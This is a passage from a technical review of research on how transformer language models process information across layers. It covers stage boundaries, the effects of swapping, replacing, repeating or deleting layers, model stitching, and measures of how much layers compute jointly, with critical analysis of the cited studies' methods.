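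| Logit lens starts to show intermediate concepts | 62% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Logit lens shows words for relatives | 67% | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models |
| Prediction neurons are most common | 85% | 16 open models |
| Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons | Last 10% | 16 open models |
| Jacobian lens readings switch to the next token | After 92% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The two schemes match most closely near the end, where both place a change associated with settling on the next token in roughly the last tenth of the stack. The four-stage scheme gives no definite depth for the end of detokenization, so that transition is hard to compare with the boundary at 38%. The four-stage scheme's midpoint change falls well inside the workspace, which Gurnee and colleagues treat as a single region.

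They did find a possible division within that region when they compared the three lenses. From about layer 38 to 58, the Jacobian lens recovered intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly missed. From layer 62, the logit lens began to recover them too. This may be the same change that Lad and colleagues saw at the midpoint, since in both cases the states became easier for the unembedding to decode. But the models differ in size and training, and the two studies mostly used different measures, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

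Small differences in relative depth mean little. Llama 3.2 1B has only 16 layers, so moving a boundary by one layer shifts it by about six percentage points. Larger differences may reflect training. Curth and colleagues found that the depth at which family words became readable varied between model families but was similar across model sizes within a family. Because the architectures were alike, the researchers suggest that training determines how closely the middle states match the unembedding's format.

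### Whether boundaries move with difficulty

If stages had fixed boundaries, harder questions would pass through them at the same depths as easier ones. Curth and colleagues tested this with their family stories, which required a model to combine two to ten relationships. In most of the smaller models, family words first appeared in the logit lens at the same layer regardless of story length. In several larger ones, including Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they appeared several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones.

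They also used patching to follow information from one position to another. They started with stories about brothers and sisters and replaced one relationship, for instance "brother" with "father", so that the correct answer changed. They then patched a single state from the original story into the altered one and calculated

recovery = (d_patched − d_altered) / (d_original − d_altered)

where d is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. If d is 4 for the original story, −2 for the altered one and 1 after patching, recovery is 0.5. High recovery at the replaced word means that the later layers still depend on the information at that position. High recovery at the last token means that the information has already arrived there.

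In longer stories, recovery at the replaced word began to fall at earlier layers, so the models started moving information to other positions sooner. On average, recovery at the last token also began to rise earlier, but this did not happen when Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment with more varied relationships. They describe the evidence for adaptive use of depth in pretrained models as limited. Two 2025 studies, by Csordás and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, had found no sign that models use more of their depth for harder tasks. Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu's group might have missed the effect because it defined difficulty more loosely and averaged over many tokens.

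Additional training had clearer effects. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, either by making small low-rank changes to only the attention matrices or by adjusting every weight. After the limited training, family words became readable at about the same depth as before, and the early layers still exchanged little information about relationships between positions. After full training, family words became readable much earlier, especially in the larger models, and the correct answer appeared later for harder stories. The fully trained models moved information between positions at all depths, but they could no longer model ordinary language.

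The early stage therefore isn't a fixed requirement of the architecture. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model must reserve its early layers for combining tokens as long as it needs to handle general text. The results also show that a boundary might mean two different things, since the depth at which an answer becomes readable can vary between questions while the early layers keep the same role for all of them.

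### From a stage to an interface

A change in statistics is evidence for a stage but not for an interface, because two states can be similar by a statistic even if later layers could not use one in place of the other. For example, rotating all the states at one layer leaves CKA unchanged, but the next layer would compute the wrong updates from the rotated states.

A block of similar states can also appear without any change in what the later layers use. Suppose one layer writes a very large value that varies between tokens, and the value persists through all later layers but none of them uses it. It would dominate the comparison between states, so the states after that layer would resemble each other and differ from those before it. The statistics would show a boundary where the value first appeared, even though it had no effect on the model's predictions.

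Interventions are better evidence, and those on the workspace give mixed results for the four tests of a typed interface. One experiment bears on whether the format is fixed. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the lens's directions for two concepts, such as two countries, while the model answered different questions about one of them. The model gave the answer for the other concept in 42 of 48 cases for facts about countries, less often for months, rarely for animals, and in none of 48 cases for relations between numbers. Doubling the strength of the swap often produced the expected answer in the failed cases, so the directions may have been right but the swap too weak. The format may therefore be shared for some kinds of concept, while the lens captures it only partly for others.

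If the lens's directions count as the declared content, the workspace fails the test of reliance on declared content. Dehaene and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. Claude answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but still wrote in Spanish when it continued the passage. The later layers must have obtained the language from some other part of the state.

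No one has tested encapsulation or substitution at these boundaries. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the processing outside the workspace consists of encapsulated modules.

Nanda suggests why a common format might develop without such modules. If many parts of a model produce a concept such as "basketball" and many others use it, they don't each need their own code for it if the model represents it with one consistent direction per layer. He compares this to well-organized software with clear APIs, the agreed forms in which programs exchange requests and data. He adds that a concept may not follow the shared format if only one circuit produces it and only one other uses it. Such a format would be closer to a shared convention than to an interface between two stages, because it would apply throughout the middle layers and some circuits would still use their own codes.

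## Whether layers can be swapped, replaced, repeated or transplanted

If the middle layers of a model share a format, we should be able to reorder them, substitute one for another or attach them to layers from another model. Substitution is the strictest test of an interface because the later layers have to work with the replacement's output. But some rearrangements do little harm whether or not there is an interface.

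### Why swapping is milder than replacing

Let i and j be neighbouring layers, with i first, and let h be the state that enters i. The state after both layers is

h + gᵢ(h) + gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h))

If the updates are small, layer j's update is about gⱼ + Jⱼgᵢ, where gⱼ is the update it would make at h and Jⱼ is the Jacobian of that update. The second term approximates δ, the dependence between layers that Kim and Lim defined. In the swapped order, layer i's update is about gᵢ + Jᵢgⱼ. The two final states therefore differ by about

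Jⱼgᵢ − Jᵢgⱼ

Both orders include the layers' updates, gᵢ and gⱼ, in full, so a swap changes only how the layers affect each other. If every update were ten times smaller, the Jacobians would be too, and the effect of a swap would shrink by a factor of a hundred. Replacing layer j with a copy of layer i changes the state by about gᵢ − gⱼ, and deleting layer j changes it by about the length of gⱼ. Both of these effects would shrink only by a factor of ten.

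If both layers in the two-layer example made updates a tenth as large, the normal order would take (2, 1) to (2.03, 1.1) and the swapped order would take it to (2, 1.1), a difference of 0.03. Deleting layer 0 would leave (2, 1), which differs from the normal result by about 0.10. With full-size updates, the two changes have almost the same effect: swapping the layers changes the result by 3, and deleting layer 0 changes it by 3.2.

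A model can still perform well after two layers are swapped just because their updates are small compared with the residual stream. With pre-layer normalization, this is more likely in late layers, where the stream has grown. Good performance after a swap also doesn't show that the layers are independent, because swapping two identical layers has no effect, however strongly the second depends on the first.

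The same approximation shows when replacing a layer should be worse than deleting it. Deleting a layer changes the state by the length of its update. Replacing it with a layer whose update is equally long but at right angles changes the state by about 1.4 times that length. For updates of equal length, replacement is the smaller change only if they are less than 60 degrees apart.

### Rearranging the middle of the stack

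Lad and colleagues deleted or swapped one or two layers at a time. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged whole runs of middle layers in Llama 2 and BERT-Large, leaving the first and last layers in place. They did not retrain Llama 2, but they briefly fine-tuned BERT as part of its usual evaluation. The title compares the layers to painters who pass a canvas along a line, each adding a few strokes.

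The table lists the arrangements from least to most harmful for Llama 2 7B, judged by the median score on five benchmarks.

| Arrangement | What happens to the middle layers |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All receive the same state, and the average of their outputs goes through them again, for three passes in total |
| Random order | Each runs once, in a shuffled order |
| Reverse order | Each runs once, from last to first |
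| Parallel | All receive the same state, and the average of their outputs goes to the final layers |
| Skip | None of them runs |
| Middle repeat | Copies of the central layer replace them all |

Running the middle layers in reverse order worked better than skipping them. This is good evidence that the middle layers share a format, since they still made useful updates when they received states from the wrong depth. If each layer had needed a different format, its updates should have been closer to noise, and reversing the layers would probably have been worse than skipping them.

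Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one lowered scores the most, and they soon fell to the level of random guessing. The middle layers therefore seem to share a format but perform different functions. The approximation also predicts this drop in scores if the layers' updates point in sufficiently different directions. Each copy also adds a similar update, so the error builds up. Sun and colleagues found that states drifted apart across layers in the model with copies, but kept the normal pattern of similarity in the model with skipped layers.

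"Transformer Layers as Painters" ran several layers in parallel, averaged their outputs, and looped the average back through the same layers, because some layers might contribute only after others have written something. The best number of passes was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers, which seems to support this idea, but the averaging offers a simpler explanation. Averaging the outputs of M layers adds only 1/M of the sum of their updates to their shared input, so it takes about M passes to add as much as the normal stack does. Looping may help mainly by restoring the size of the total update.

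Order mattered most for the maths problems in GSM8K and the science questions in ARC, and less for tests of common sense. In one example, Llama 2 with parallel layers set up the right calculation for the price of three sets of clothes, but worked out 3 × 16.50 as 50.50. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends more on the order of steps within a single pass. Another possible reason is that a written solution needs many correct tokens in a row, so any damage to the model has more chances to cause an error.

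The results for Mistral 7B were similar, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order. The architecture therefore does not guarantee tolerance of reordering.

### Swapping and replacing pairs of layers

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares swapping and replacement by measuring the KL divergence between a model's original and altered predictions. In replacement, either layer of a pair can be copied over the other, and the pair's score is the larger of the two resulting divergences.

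GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, which make 276 pairs. Replacing one layer in a pair with the other gave a KL divergence below 0.10 for 98 pairs, including most pairs within layers 3 to 12. The lowest value was 0.036, for layers 4 and 5, while layers 0 and 1 gave 2.60. The study describes the first and last layers as highly specialized, with values above 2.0 for every pair that includes either. This cannot be true of every pair that includes the last layer, because the study also reports values below 0.10 for all neighbouring layers except 0 and 1, and so for layers 22 and 23.

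A low score does not show that two layers do the same thing. Deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by only 5.1%, so a copy of layer 4 had little lost function to replace. Averaging the weights of layers 4 and 5 into a single layer raised perplexity by 677%. Layers that compute similar functions can still have different weights, for example because their neurons are in a different order, so averaging the weights may produce a layer that works like neither.

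In Qwen3-8B, replacement did much more harm than swapping. Among 102 pairs of layers up to three apart, 18 swaps but no replacements gave a KL divergence below 0.10. For layers 25 and 26, the divergence was 0.334 after replacement and 0.056 after swapping. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacement gave a divergence below 0.05 for 27 of the 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, though swapping still did less harm in every case. Neighbouring layers can therefore replace each other much better in Llama 3.1 8B than in Qwen3-8B, even though the two models have broadly similar architectures.

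The advantage of swapping over replacement also depends on the distance between the layers. In Qwen3-8B, the KL divergence of a swap was on average about half that of a replacement for neighbouring layers, and about the same for layers three apart. The derivation accounts for this difference by the number of pairs of layers whose order is reversed. Swapping neighbours reverses one pair, while swapping layers three apart reverses five, because each swapped layer also changes order with the two layers between them.

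In Pythia 1.4B, replacing layers produced a higher KL divergence than swapping them, and the average gap grew from 0.034 before training to 0.403 at the end. This would happen if neighbouring layers learned increasingly different updates, which would make replacement more harmful but would not in itself make order more important.

### Choosing layers to delete

Deleting layers makes a model smaller and faster. Panuganti (2026), in *CircuitProbe*, summarizes two 2024 studies of this. *ShortGPT* found that some models lost surprisingly little performance when up to 25% of their layers were removed, and *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* found that later layers often contribute less to the output than earlier ones. Sun and colleagues report that the pruned models in a third study, *Shortened LLaMA*, remained worse at factual questions and long answers even after retraining.

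If a measure of redundancy is sound, the layers it marks as redundant should be safe to delete. Garcia tested several measures by deleting the layers they marked, and the table shows how much perplexity rose. SLEB, the method in the last row, uses sample text to find the layer whose deletion does the least harm, deletes it, and repeats the search.

| How the layers were chosen | Qwen3-8B, 1 layer | Qwen3-8B, 3 layers | Llama 3.1 8B, 1 layer | Llama 3.1 8B, 3 layers |
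|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least harm from swapping | 2.5% | 10.2% | 9.2% | 40.3% |
| Least harm from replacement | 11.2% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 39.1% |
| Most similar states (CKA) | 9.6% | 24.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Random choice | 6.6% | 17.2% | 20.2% | 40.4% |
| SLEB | 2.5% | 11.2% | 9.2% | 28.3% |

In Qwen3-8B, deleting layer 7, chosen using CKA, did nearly four times as much damage as deleting layer 17, chosen using swapping. Deleting a randomly chosen layer also did less damage than deleting layer 7.

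In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping and replacement were equally good guides to which layers to delete, but for three deletions neither was clearly better than a random choice. The case for swapping in Qwen3-8B is also weaker than it looks in the table, because the 10.2% figure is for layers chosen close together. When Garcia spread the three deletions out, perplexity rose by 15.3%, close to the random result. Across pairs of layers in Qwen3-8B, harm from deletion had a rank correlation of 0.78 with harm from replacement and only 0.62 with harm from swapping. Replacement was the better guide over the whole stack, but it was wrong about which layers were safest to delete.

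Perplexity can also miss damage. Deleting a single layer chosen by swapping reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the exact last word of a passage, to 74.9% of its original value.

### Running layers twice

When a model runs a layer twice, the second run adds another update, computed from the first run's output. In the two-layer example, repeating layer 0 changes nothing, because the first run has already made the two numbers equal. Repeating layer 1 adds 3 to the first number again. A layer is therefore safe to repeat if the first run leaves little for the second to add, but may not be if it adds the same amount every time.

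Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, tested repeating every possible run of consecutive layers in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B, without changing any weights. Each altered model answered 16 arithmetic questions and 16 questions about emotions in social situations. Repeating middle layers often raised the scores, while repeating layers near either end lowered them. The best block, layers 24 to 34, raised the arithmetic score by 0.120 and the emotion score by 0.090, on scales from 0 to 1.

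Ng explains this pattern by comparing the states for four sentences: a fact about photosynthesis, a line of poetry about the moon, and Chinese translations of both. The average cosine similarity over all layers was 0.920 between a sentence and its translation, and 0.882 between different sentences in the same language. Ng concludes that the middle layers represent content largely independently of language, and that a model can run them again because their inputs and outputs are alike.

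Four sentences are a very small sample, and the second conclusion does not follow from the first. The comparison shows that two texts have similar states at the same layer, but repeating layers requires the same text to have similar states at different layers.

Ng also repeated the comparison after subtracting the average of the four states at each layer. In the middle layers, translations were then very similar to each other, while sentences in the same language were not. Ng takes this as a sign that the model actively separates content from language. But four vectors sum to zero once their average is subtracted. If they are equally long, their six pairwise cosine similarities always add up to −2, so some can rise only if others fall.

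In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) tested how repeating and skipping blocks of layers in Qwen3-8B affected its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy most. Accuracy collapsed when a repeated or skipped block included layers from both before and after layer 6. Skipping layers beyond layer 25 had little effect. Both depths coincided with changes in the token predictions they read from each layer.

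A block that spans the break at layer 6 also contains the layers next to it, so the break could be either a boundary between two stages or a single layer that the model cannot do without. Results from Garcia fit the second explanation. Deleting only layer 6 of Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 73.9%, compared with 9.6% for deleting only layer 7.

The two studies also differ on the late layers. Deleting layers 31 and 32 raised perplexity by 31.9% in one, while skipping late layers hardly affected multiple-choice answers in the other, so whether a model can do without a layer depends on which of its outputs are measured.

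Westerhoff and colleagues also searched for a separate arrangement of skipped and repeated blocks, called a program, for each question, following a method by Li and colleagues (2026). On the easiest of five sets of maths questions, Qwen3-8B in its normal order got 48.2% right, while the search found a program that gave the right answer for 88.5%. The 88.5% is an upper limit, because the search used the correct answers to choose among many attempts. Across all six models and five sets, the five best programs from a fixed list together solved 43% of questions. Five random samples from the unaltered models solved 37%, so most of that success came from having several attempts.

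The programs probably do not add much new reasoning. They corrected wrong answers that were close to the right one about 1.5 times as often as unrelated wrong answers. Li and colleagues reported that a small network trained to choose a program for each question improved accuracy. In the reproduction of their setup, the network's gains came from fixing the format of the answers, and a single fixed program did better than the network. With a prompt that prevented format errors, the network's first choice was always the normal layer order.

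### Whether repeated blocks are indivisible

Ng and Panuganti both describe the blocks worth repeating as circuits whose layers have to run together. *CircuitProbe* makes the stronger claim that moving a repeated block by even one layer removes the benefit or harms the model. If this were true, the blocks would have sharp boundaries and would be good candidates for modules.

In its own tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, *CircuitProbe* moved the starting point of the block five layers at a time, so the tests could not show the effect of moving it by one. The study also counts a predicted block as a success if it is within two layers of the best one, but a prediction that close would be of little use if a shift of one layer destroyed the gain. For Qwen3-8B, its method predicted useful blocks at layers 8 to 10 and 33 to 35, far from the layers 18 to 22 that worked best in the map by Westerhoff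 and colleagues, although that map covered only one kind of test.

The gains are uncertain because the tests were small. The reasoning scores in *CircuitProbe* are multiples of 1/17, so there were probably 17 questions. Repeating three early layers of Mistral-7B raised its score on them from 29.4% to 70.6%, or seven more correct answers. On a broader test with 250 questions, repetition lowered Mistral's accuracy from 52.8% to 47.2%. Qwen2.5-7B also lost accuracy on that test. The four smaller models gained between 0.4 percentage points (one question) and 10 percentage points.

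Ng later retested 397 of the most promising arrangements of Qwen3.5-27B on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 questions about emotions. No arrangement had a higher total gain than any of the four blocks in the table without adding more layers than that block.

| Repeated layers | Arithmetic gain | Emotion gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| 31 to 33 | 0.021 | 0.097 | 0.118 |
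| 30 to 34 | 0.028 | 0.098 | 0.126 |
| 26 to 33 | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.129 |

Repeating layer 33 alone gave 87% of the best block's gain. Ng interprets these results as evidence for a small circuit around layers 30 to 34 that performs a complete operation. But if those layers worked only as a unit, repeating one of them should have achieved little. The results fit better with the view that repeating layer 33 helps on its own and repeating its neighbours adds slightly to the effect.

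These gains are probably too high, because the four winners were chosen and scored on the same questions. The differences between the four are also small compared with the difference between the two tests' results. No single-layer repeat gained more than 0.013 on the original 16 emotion questions, but layer 33, one of the layers tested, gained 0.095 on the larger set.

The per-question programs don't settle the matter either, because the typical length of a useful block depends partly on the search method. With the search that Westerhoff and colleagues designed, most skipped or repeated blocks in five of the six models were longer than one layer. With the search that Li and colleagues released, 70% to 81% of blocks were single layers, probably because it tried longer blocks only as a program's first change.

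When a successful program made several changes to the stack, undoing one of them made the answer wrong again in 45% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. The changes often depended on each other, but they could be in quite different parts of the stack, so this is not evidence that neighbouring layers form a unit.

### Joining a base model to its fine-tuned version

Stitching replaces a much larger part of a network. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) joined the lower layers of base models to the upper layers of the same models fine-tuned to imitate example conversations, and the other way round, without an adapter. Every combination produced fluent text, with perplexities of 8.2 to 9.4 for OLMo 2 7B and 6.0 to 6.7 for Apertus 1.5 8B.

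This substitution worked well, but it was an easy test because both parts came from the same pretrained weights and therefore shared the same coordinates. The two versions also had very similar states for the prompt text, with a CKA of at least 0.97.

A model's behaviour can change even if its text is still fluent. Laubrock asked the models whether a human or an AI had written summaries of textbook chapters, and measured how well their answers separated the human summaries from the AI ones. The measure, d′, is zero at chance and negative if the model leans more towards "AI" for the human summaries than for the AI ones. The table shows the results for Apertus, which has 32 layers.

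| First 8 layers | Last 24 layers | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |

The first eight layers largely determined whether the model could tell the texts apart. But a model with fine-tuned lower layers and base upper layers did worse than both the base model and the fine-tuned model. One explanation is that the upper layers had adapted to the changes in the lower layers during fine-tuning, in which case the base and fine-tuned layers were not fully interchangeable.

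Another explanation is that the judgments were close to chance, so a small disturbance could reorder the texts. As a control, Laubrock stitched the same models and tested them on judging whether statements were true, a task that fine-tuning had hardly affected. The combinations stayed within or close to the range of their parent models. This shows that stitching does not disrupt judgments in general, but because the models were far above chance on this task, it doesn't rule out the near-chance explanation for the textbook summaries.

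In a patching experiment, exchanging the states for the text itself between the base and fine-tuned models after layer 16 changed nothing, but exchanging the states for the question and answer cue that followed the text transferred the whole difference between the models. Classifiers trained on one model also worked on the other at the positions of the text, but in the upper third of the network they were much less accurate at the last position. The two models seem to share a format for the text and to differ more at the positions where they form the answer.

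### Joining separately trained models

Separately trained models do not share coordinates, so researchers usually need an adapter to join them. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined two 24-layer vision models, DINOv2 (trained on images alone) and SigLIP2 (trained on images with text). They used a small two-layer network as the adapter and kept the models' original weights fixed.

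The researchers first trained the adapter to reproduce the second model's own state at the joint. The remaining error there was tiny, but the final states were much further from those of the second model, especially when the joint was in an early layer. If e is the error at the joint, the error in the final state is about

(I + J_{L−1}) … (I + Jₗ) e

where I is the identity matrix, l is the first layer after the joint and L − 1 is the last layer. This product can stretch an error in one direction a great deal and hardly affect an error in another.

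Mai and colleagues then trained the adapter to match the second model's final states instead. The final error fell sharply, while the error at the joint stayed about as small as before. The two adapters had similar errors at the joint but very different effects, presumably because their errors lay in different directions. Thrash and colleagues found the same kind of sensitivity when they pruned directions from the residual stream. The distance between two states is therefore a poor test of whether the next layers can use one in place of the other.

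Accuracy improved less. With a joint after layer 2 of DINOv2, an adapter trained to match states at the joint classified satellite images with 49.4% accuracy, and one trained to match final states reached 51.4%. SigLIP2 alone reached 53.5%. Training the adapter directly on the classification task gave only 25.1%, perhaps because the training signal had to pass back through many fixed layers. Matching final states first and then training on the task gave 51.7% with the joint after layer 2 and 71.8% with it after layer 22.

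These joined models also outperformed controls in which the same kind of adapter connected a model to itself, so the adapter's extra capacity doesn't fully explain the gains. But the adapter, like a tuned lens's translator, may perform some of the later layers' computation, so its success doesn't show that the two models represent the same variables.

In *KLAS*, Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026) chose where to join two vision models by training a linear classifier on the states after each block and comparing the classifiers' predictions using KL divergence. This method recovered 88.9% of a set of joints that had worked well in an earlier experiment, while CKA, which measures similarity between states, recovered only 5.5%. As with the deletions in Qwen3-8B, similarity between states was a poor guide to which layers could be substituted. However, the stitched networks had further training,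 so their accuracy does not show how compatible the layers were before that training.

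## How much a layer's computation depends on earlier layers

A model may still predict well after a layer is deleted because its later layers hardly depend on that layer and make the same updates without it. Alternatively, the later layers may depend on it heavily but make different updates that compensate for the loss. Researchers can't tell which has happened from the model's predictions alone, so they have to measure how the later updates change.

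### Shallow paths and gradual refinement

Both possibilities go back to work on residual networks for image recognition. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) described such a network as a collection of paths. At each block of layers, a path either goes through the block's computation or takes the skip connection around it, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting a block removes the half of the paths that go through it, whereas in a network without skip connections it breaks the only path.

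Veit and colleagues tested how much layers depend on earlier ones by deleting parts of trained networks. A 15-layer network without skip connections fell to chance accuracy whichever layer they removed. A residual network with 54 blocks hardly changed when they removed one block, except for a modest loss if that block reduced the image's resolution. Error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks or swapped more randomly chosen pairs, and it was severe by the time 20 blocks were missing. They compared the residual network to an ensemble, a group of models that vote on the answer, because an ensemble also gets gradually worse as it loses members.

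More than 95% of the paths in this network go through 19 to 35 blocks. But almost all of the training signal that reached the first layer came along paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of the total. Veit and colleagues then trained a network with 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, so long paths were never available. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes another study, which found that much wider and shallower residual networks could outperform very deep, thin ones.

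A path through 17 blocks is still a chain of 17 computations, so neighbouring blocks could still depend heavily on each other despite these results. The paths are also not separate networks, because each block applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its inputs, and its output generally cannot be divided among the incoming paths.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, developed the alternative view that residual layers repeatedly improve one estimate. If L is the loss, the error that training reduces, and an update gᵢ is small, then

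L(h + gᵢ(h)) ≈ L(h) + gᵢ(h) · ∂L/∂h

Training therefore favours updates that point against the gradient ∂L/∂h, as a step of gradient descent would. In image classifiers, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at every block, and more negative at later ones. The later blocks changed the state only slightly and corrected many images that the network had narrowly misclassified. In some networks, the first few blocks made updates up to twice as long as the state itself, and deleting the first block severely damaged performance. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early blocks mainly build new representations, while later ones refine them.

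The two accounts differ on how removing an earlier layer should affect a later one. The later layer's update should stay about the same if the layers act as an ensemble, but should make up for part of the missing update if they gradually refine a result. As an example of refinement, suppose two layers each move a number half of the remaining distance towards a target of 8. Starting from 0, layer 1 adds 4 and layer 2 adds 2, which gives 6. Without layer 1, layer 2 adds 4, so deleting a layer that contributed 4 lowers the result by only 2.

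### Isolating what layers compute together

To measure whether layers work independently, Kim and Lim start from their pair term δ, the change that an earlier layer i causes in the update of a later layer j. In the refinement example it is 2 − 4 = −2, and in a perfect ensemble it would be zero. To extend it to more than two layers, they run the state through every subset of the layers, in the normal order, and skip the rest. If F(i) is the result of running only layer i, and F(i, j) the result of running both, the pair term is

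F(i, j) − F(i) − F(j) + h

For three layers, the corresponding term is

F(1, 2, 3) − F(1, 2) − F(1, 3) − F(2, 3) + F(1) + F(2) + F(3) − h

For a set T of k layers, it is a sum over all subsets S of T, including the empty one:

U(h) = Σ (−1)^(k − |S|) F(S)

where |S| is the number of layers in S, and F of the empty set is h. This procedure, known as inclusion–exclusion, removes everything that smaller groups of layers can account for. Kim and Lim call what is left the connected component.

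For example, let the state be a single number that starts at 1. Layers 1 and 2 each add 1, and layer 3 adds max(0, x − 2), where x is the number it receives.

| Layers that run | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 |

The three-layer term is 4 − 3 − 2 − 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 1, while all three pair terms are zero. The term for layers 1 and 3, for example, is 2 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 0. Layer 3 adds something only when layers 1 and 2 have both run, so a researcher who tested the layers only in pairs from this starting state would have concluded that they were independent.

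The size of U depends on how large the layers' updates are, which changes during training. Kim and Lim therefore divide its length by the length of the last layer's actual update:

Û = ‖U(h)‖ / ‖update of the last layer in T after all the others have run‖

In the example, Û is 1. Û can exceed 1 because U also includes the updates that the last layer would make if some of the others were missing, so Û is not the fraction of the update that depends on the other layers.

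### Why joint computation does not imply an interface

Suppose that every layer's update is linear, so gᵢ(h) = Aᵢh for some matrix Aᵢ. The term for two layers is then

(I + A₂)(I + A₁)h − (I + A₁)h − (I + A₂)h + h = A₂A₁h

where I is the identity matrix. With k layers, multiplying out (I + A_k) … (I + A₁) gives one product for each subset of layers. Inclusion–exclusion cancels all of them except the product that contains every layer:

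U(h) = A_k … A₂A₁h

In Veit and colleagues' terms, this is the contribution of the single path through all k layers. It is zero only if the output of some layer on that path does not depend on what the previous layers pass along the path.

Three identical layers that each add half of the current number turn 8 into 12, then 18, then 27. The three-layer term is 0.5³ × 8 = 1, and the last update is 9, so Û is about 0.11. The layers all perform the same operation, and a single layer that multiplied its input by 3.375 could replace them. A nonzero Û shows that one layer's output feeds into the next layer's computation, but not that the layers are specialized or exchange data in a defined format.

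A large Û doesn't show this either. If every layer covers half the remaining distance to a target, as in the refinement example, Û is exactly 1 for any number of layers. If every layer covers a fifth of the remaining distance, Û is 0.25 for two layers and 0.06 for three. So if layers refine in small steps, Û should shrink quickly as the number of layers grows.

### Growth during training

Kim and Lim measured Û on Wikipedia text in five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B, for every run of two to six neighbouring layers. They compared the last checkpoint they used of each model with the untrained model or, for OLMo and Amber, with an early checkpoint. Û increased in all 35 combinations of model and run length, by factors ranging from 1.62 for pairs of layers in Pythia-1B to 64.4 for runs of six in Pythia-6.9B.

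| Layers in the run | Pythia-6.9B, untrained | Pythia-6.9B, trained | Amber-7B, early | Amber-7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.40 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

At the start of training, Û fell by roughly half or more with each additional layer, so the largest growth factors partly reflect very small starting values. After training, Û no longer shrank this way, which does not fit the simplest form of refinement, where every layer covers the same fraction of the remaining distance. In that case, a value of 0.54 for two layers would imply about 0.05 for six.

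The values for pairs are smaller than those for longer runs. If a layer's update had the same length with and without the layer before it, a Û of 0.54 would correspond to a cosine similarity of about 0.85 between the two updates. Most of a typical layer's update would then be the same without the layer before it. Pairs of layers with more similar states, measured by CKA, tended to have smaller pair terms, with rank correlations between −0.19 and −0.66 depending on the model.

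In Pythia-1.4B, the joint terms stayed near their initial size for about the first 2 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-410M, the strongest joint terms gradually concentrated in a band of early layers, after the first few. This could indicate a stage whose layers work closely together.

However, part of the growth may come from the method. For a run of six layers, U combines the last layer's updates to 32 states, and 31 of these never occur in normal use because at least one of the first five layers is missing. As training adapts a layer to the states it normally receives, its response to abnormal ones may become more erratic. This would raise Û even if no computation needed all six layers. Kim and Lim acknowledge that their ablations create unnatural states, and that testing only neighbouring layers leaves dependence over longer distances largely unmeasured.

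### Deleting the joint term

To test whether the joint term affects predictions, Kim and Lim subtracted it from the residual stream after the last layer of the run and let the remaining layers process the result. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same point. Subtracting the joint term did more damage in all 35 combinations. For runs of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied perplexity by 809, while subtracting the random vector doubled it.

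This was by far the largest gap, and the only one where the first factor was more than 100 times the second. For runs of six layers in the same model, the factors were 1,253 and 898. The gaps were small throughout for Amber-7B, where deleting the four-layer term multiplied perplexity by 1.1, compared with 1.04 for the control.

A random vector is also a weak control. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any particular direction is typically about 1/64, so it barely disturbs the directions that later layers use. The joint term consists of the last layer's possible updates, which probably lie along those directions. A better test of whether joint computation in particular matters would compare the joint term with one from another token, or with an equally long part of the layer's ordinary update.

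Some of the damage from subtracting the joint term probably comes from pushing the state outside its normal range, rather than from losing a result that later layers need. The subtraction raised Pythia-6.9B's perplexity 809-fold, from 19.3 to about 15,600. When Kim and Lim removed three neighbouring layers outright, perplexity was between 35 and 4,859 for the four blocks they report, none of which included layer 0. Subtracting the joint term can apparently do more harm than removing the layers that produce it.

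### Whether later layers build on earlier results

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured dependence across the whole stack, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer while the model processed maths problems and calculated for every later layer

change = ‖normal update − altered update‖ / ‖normal update‖

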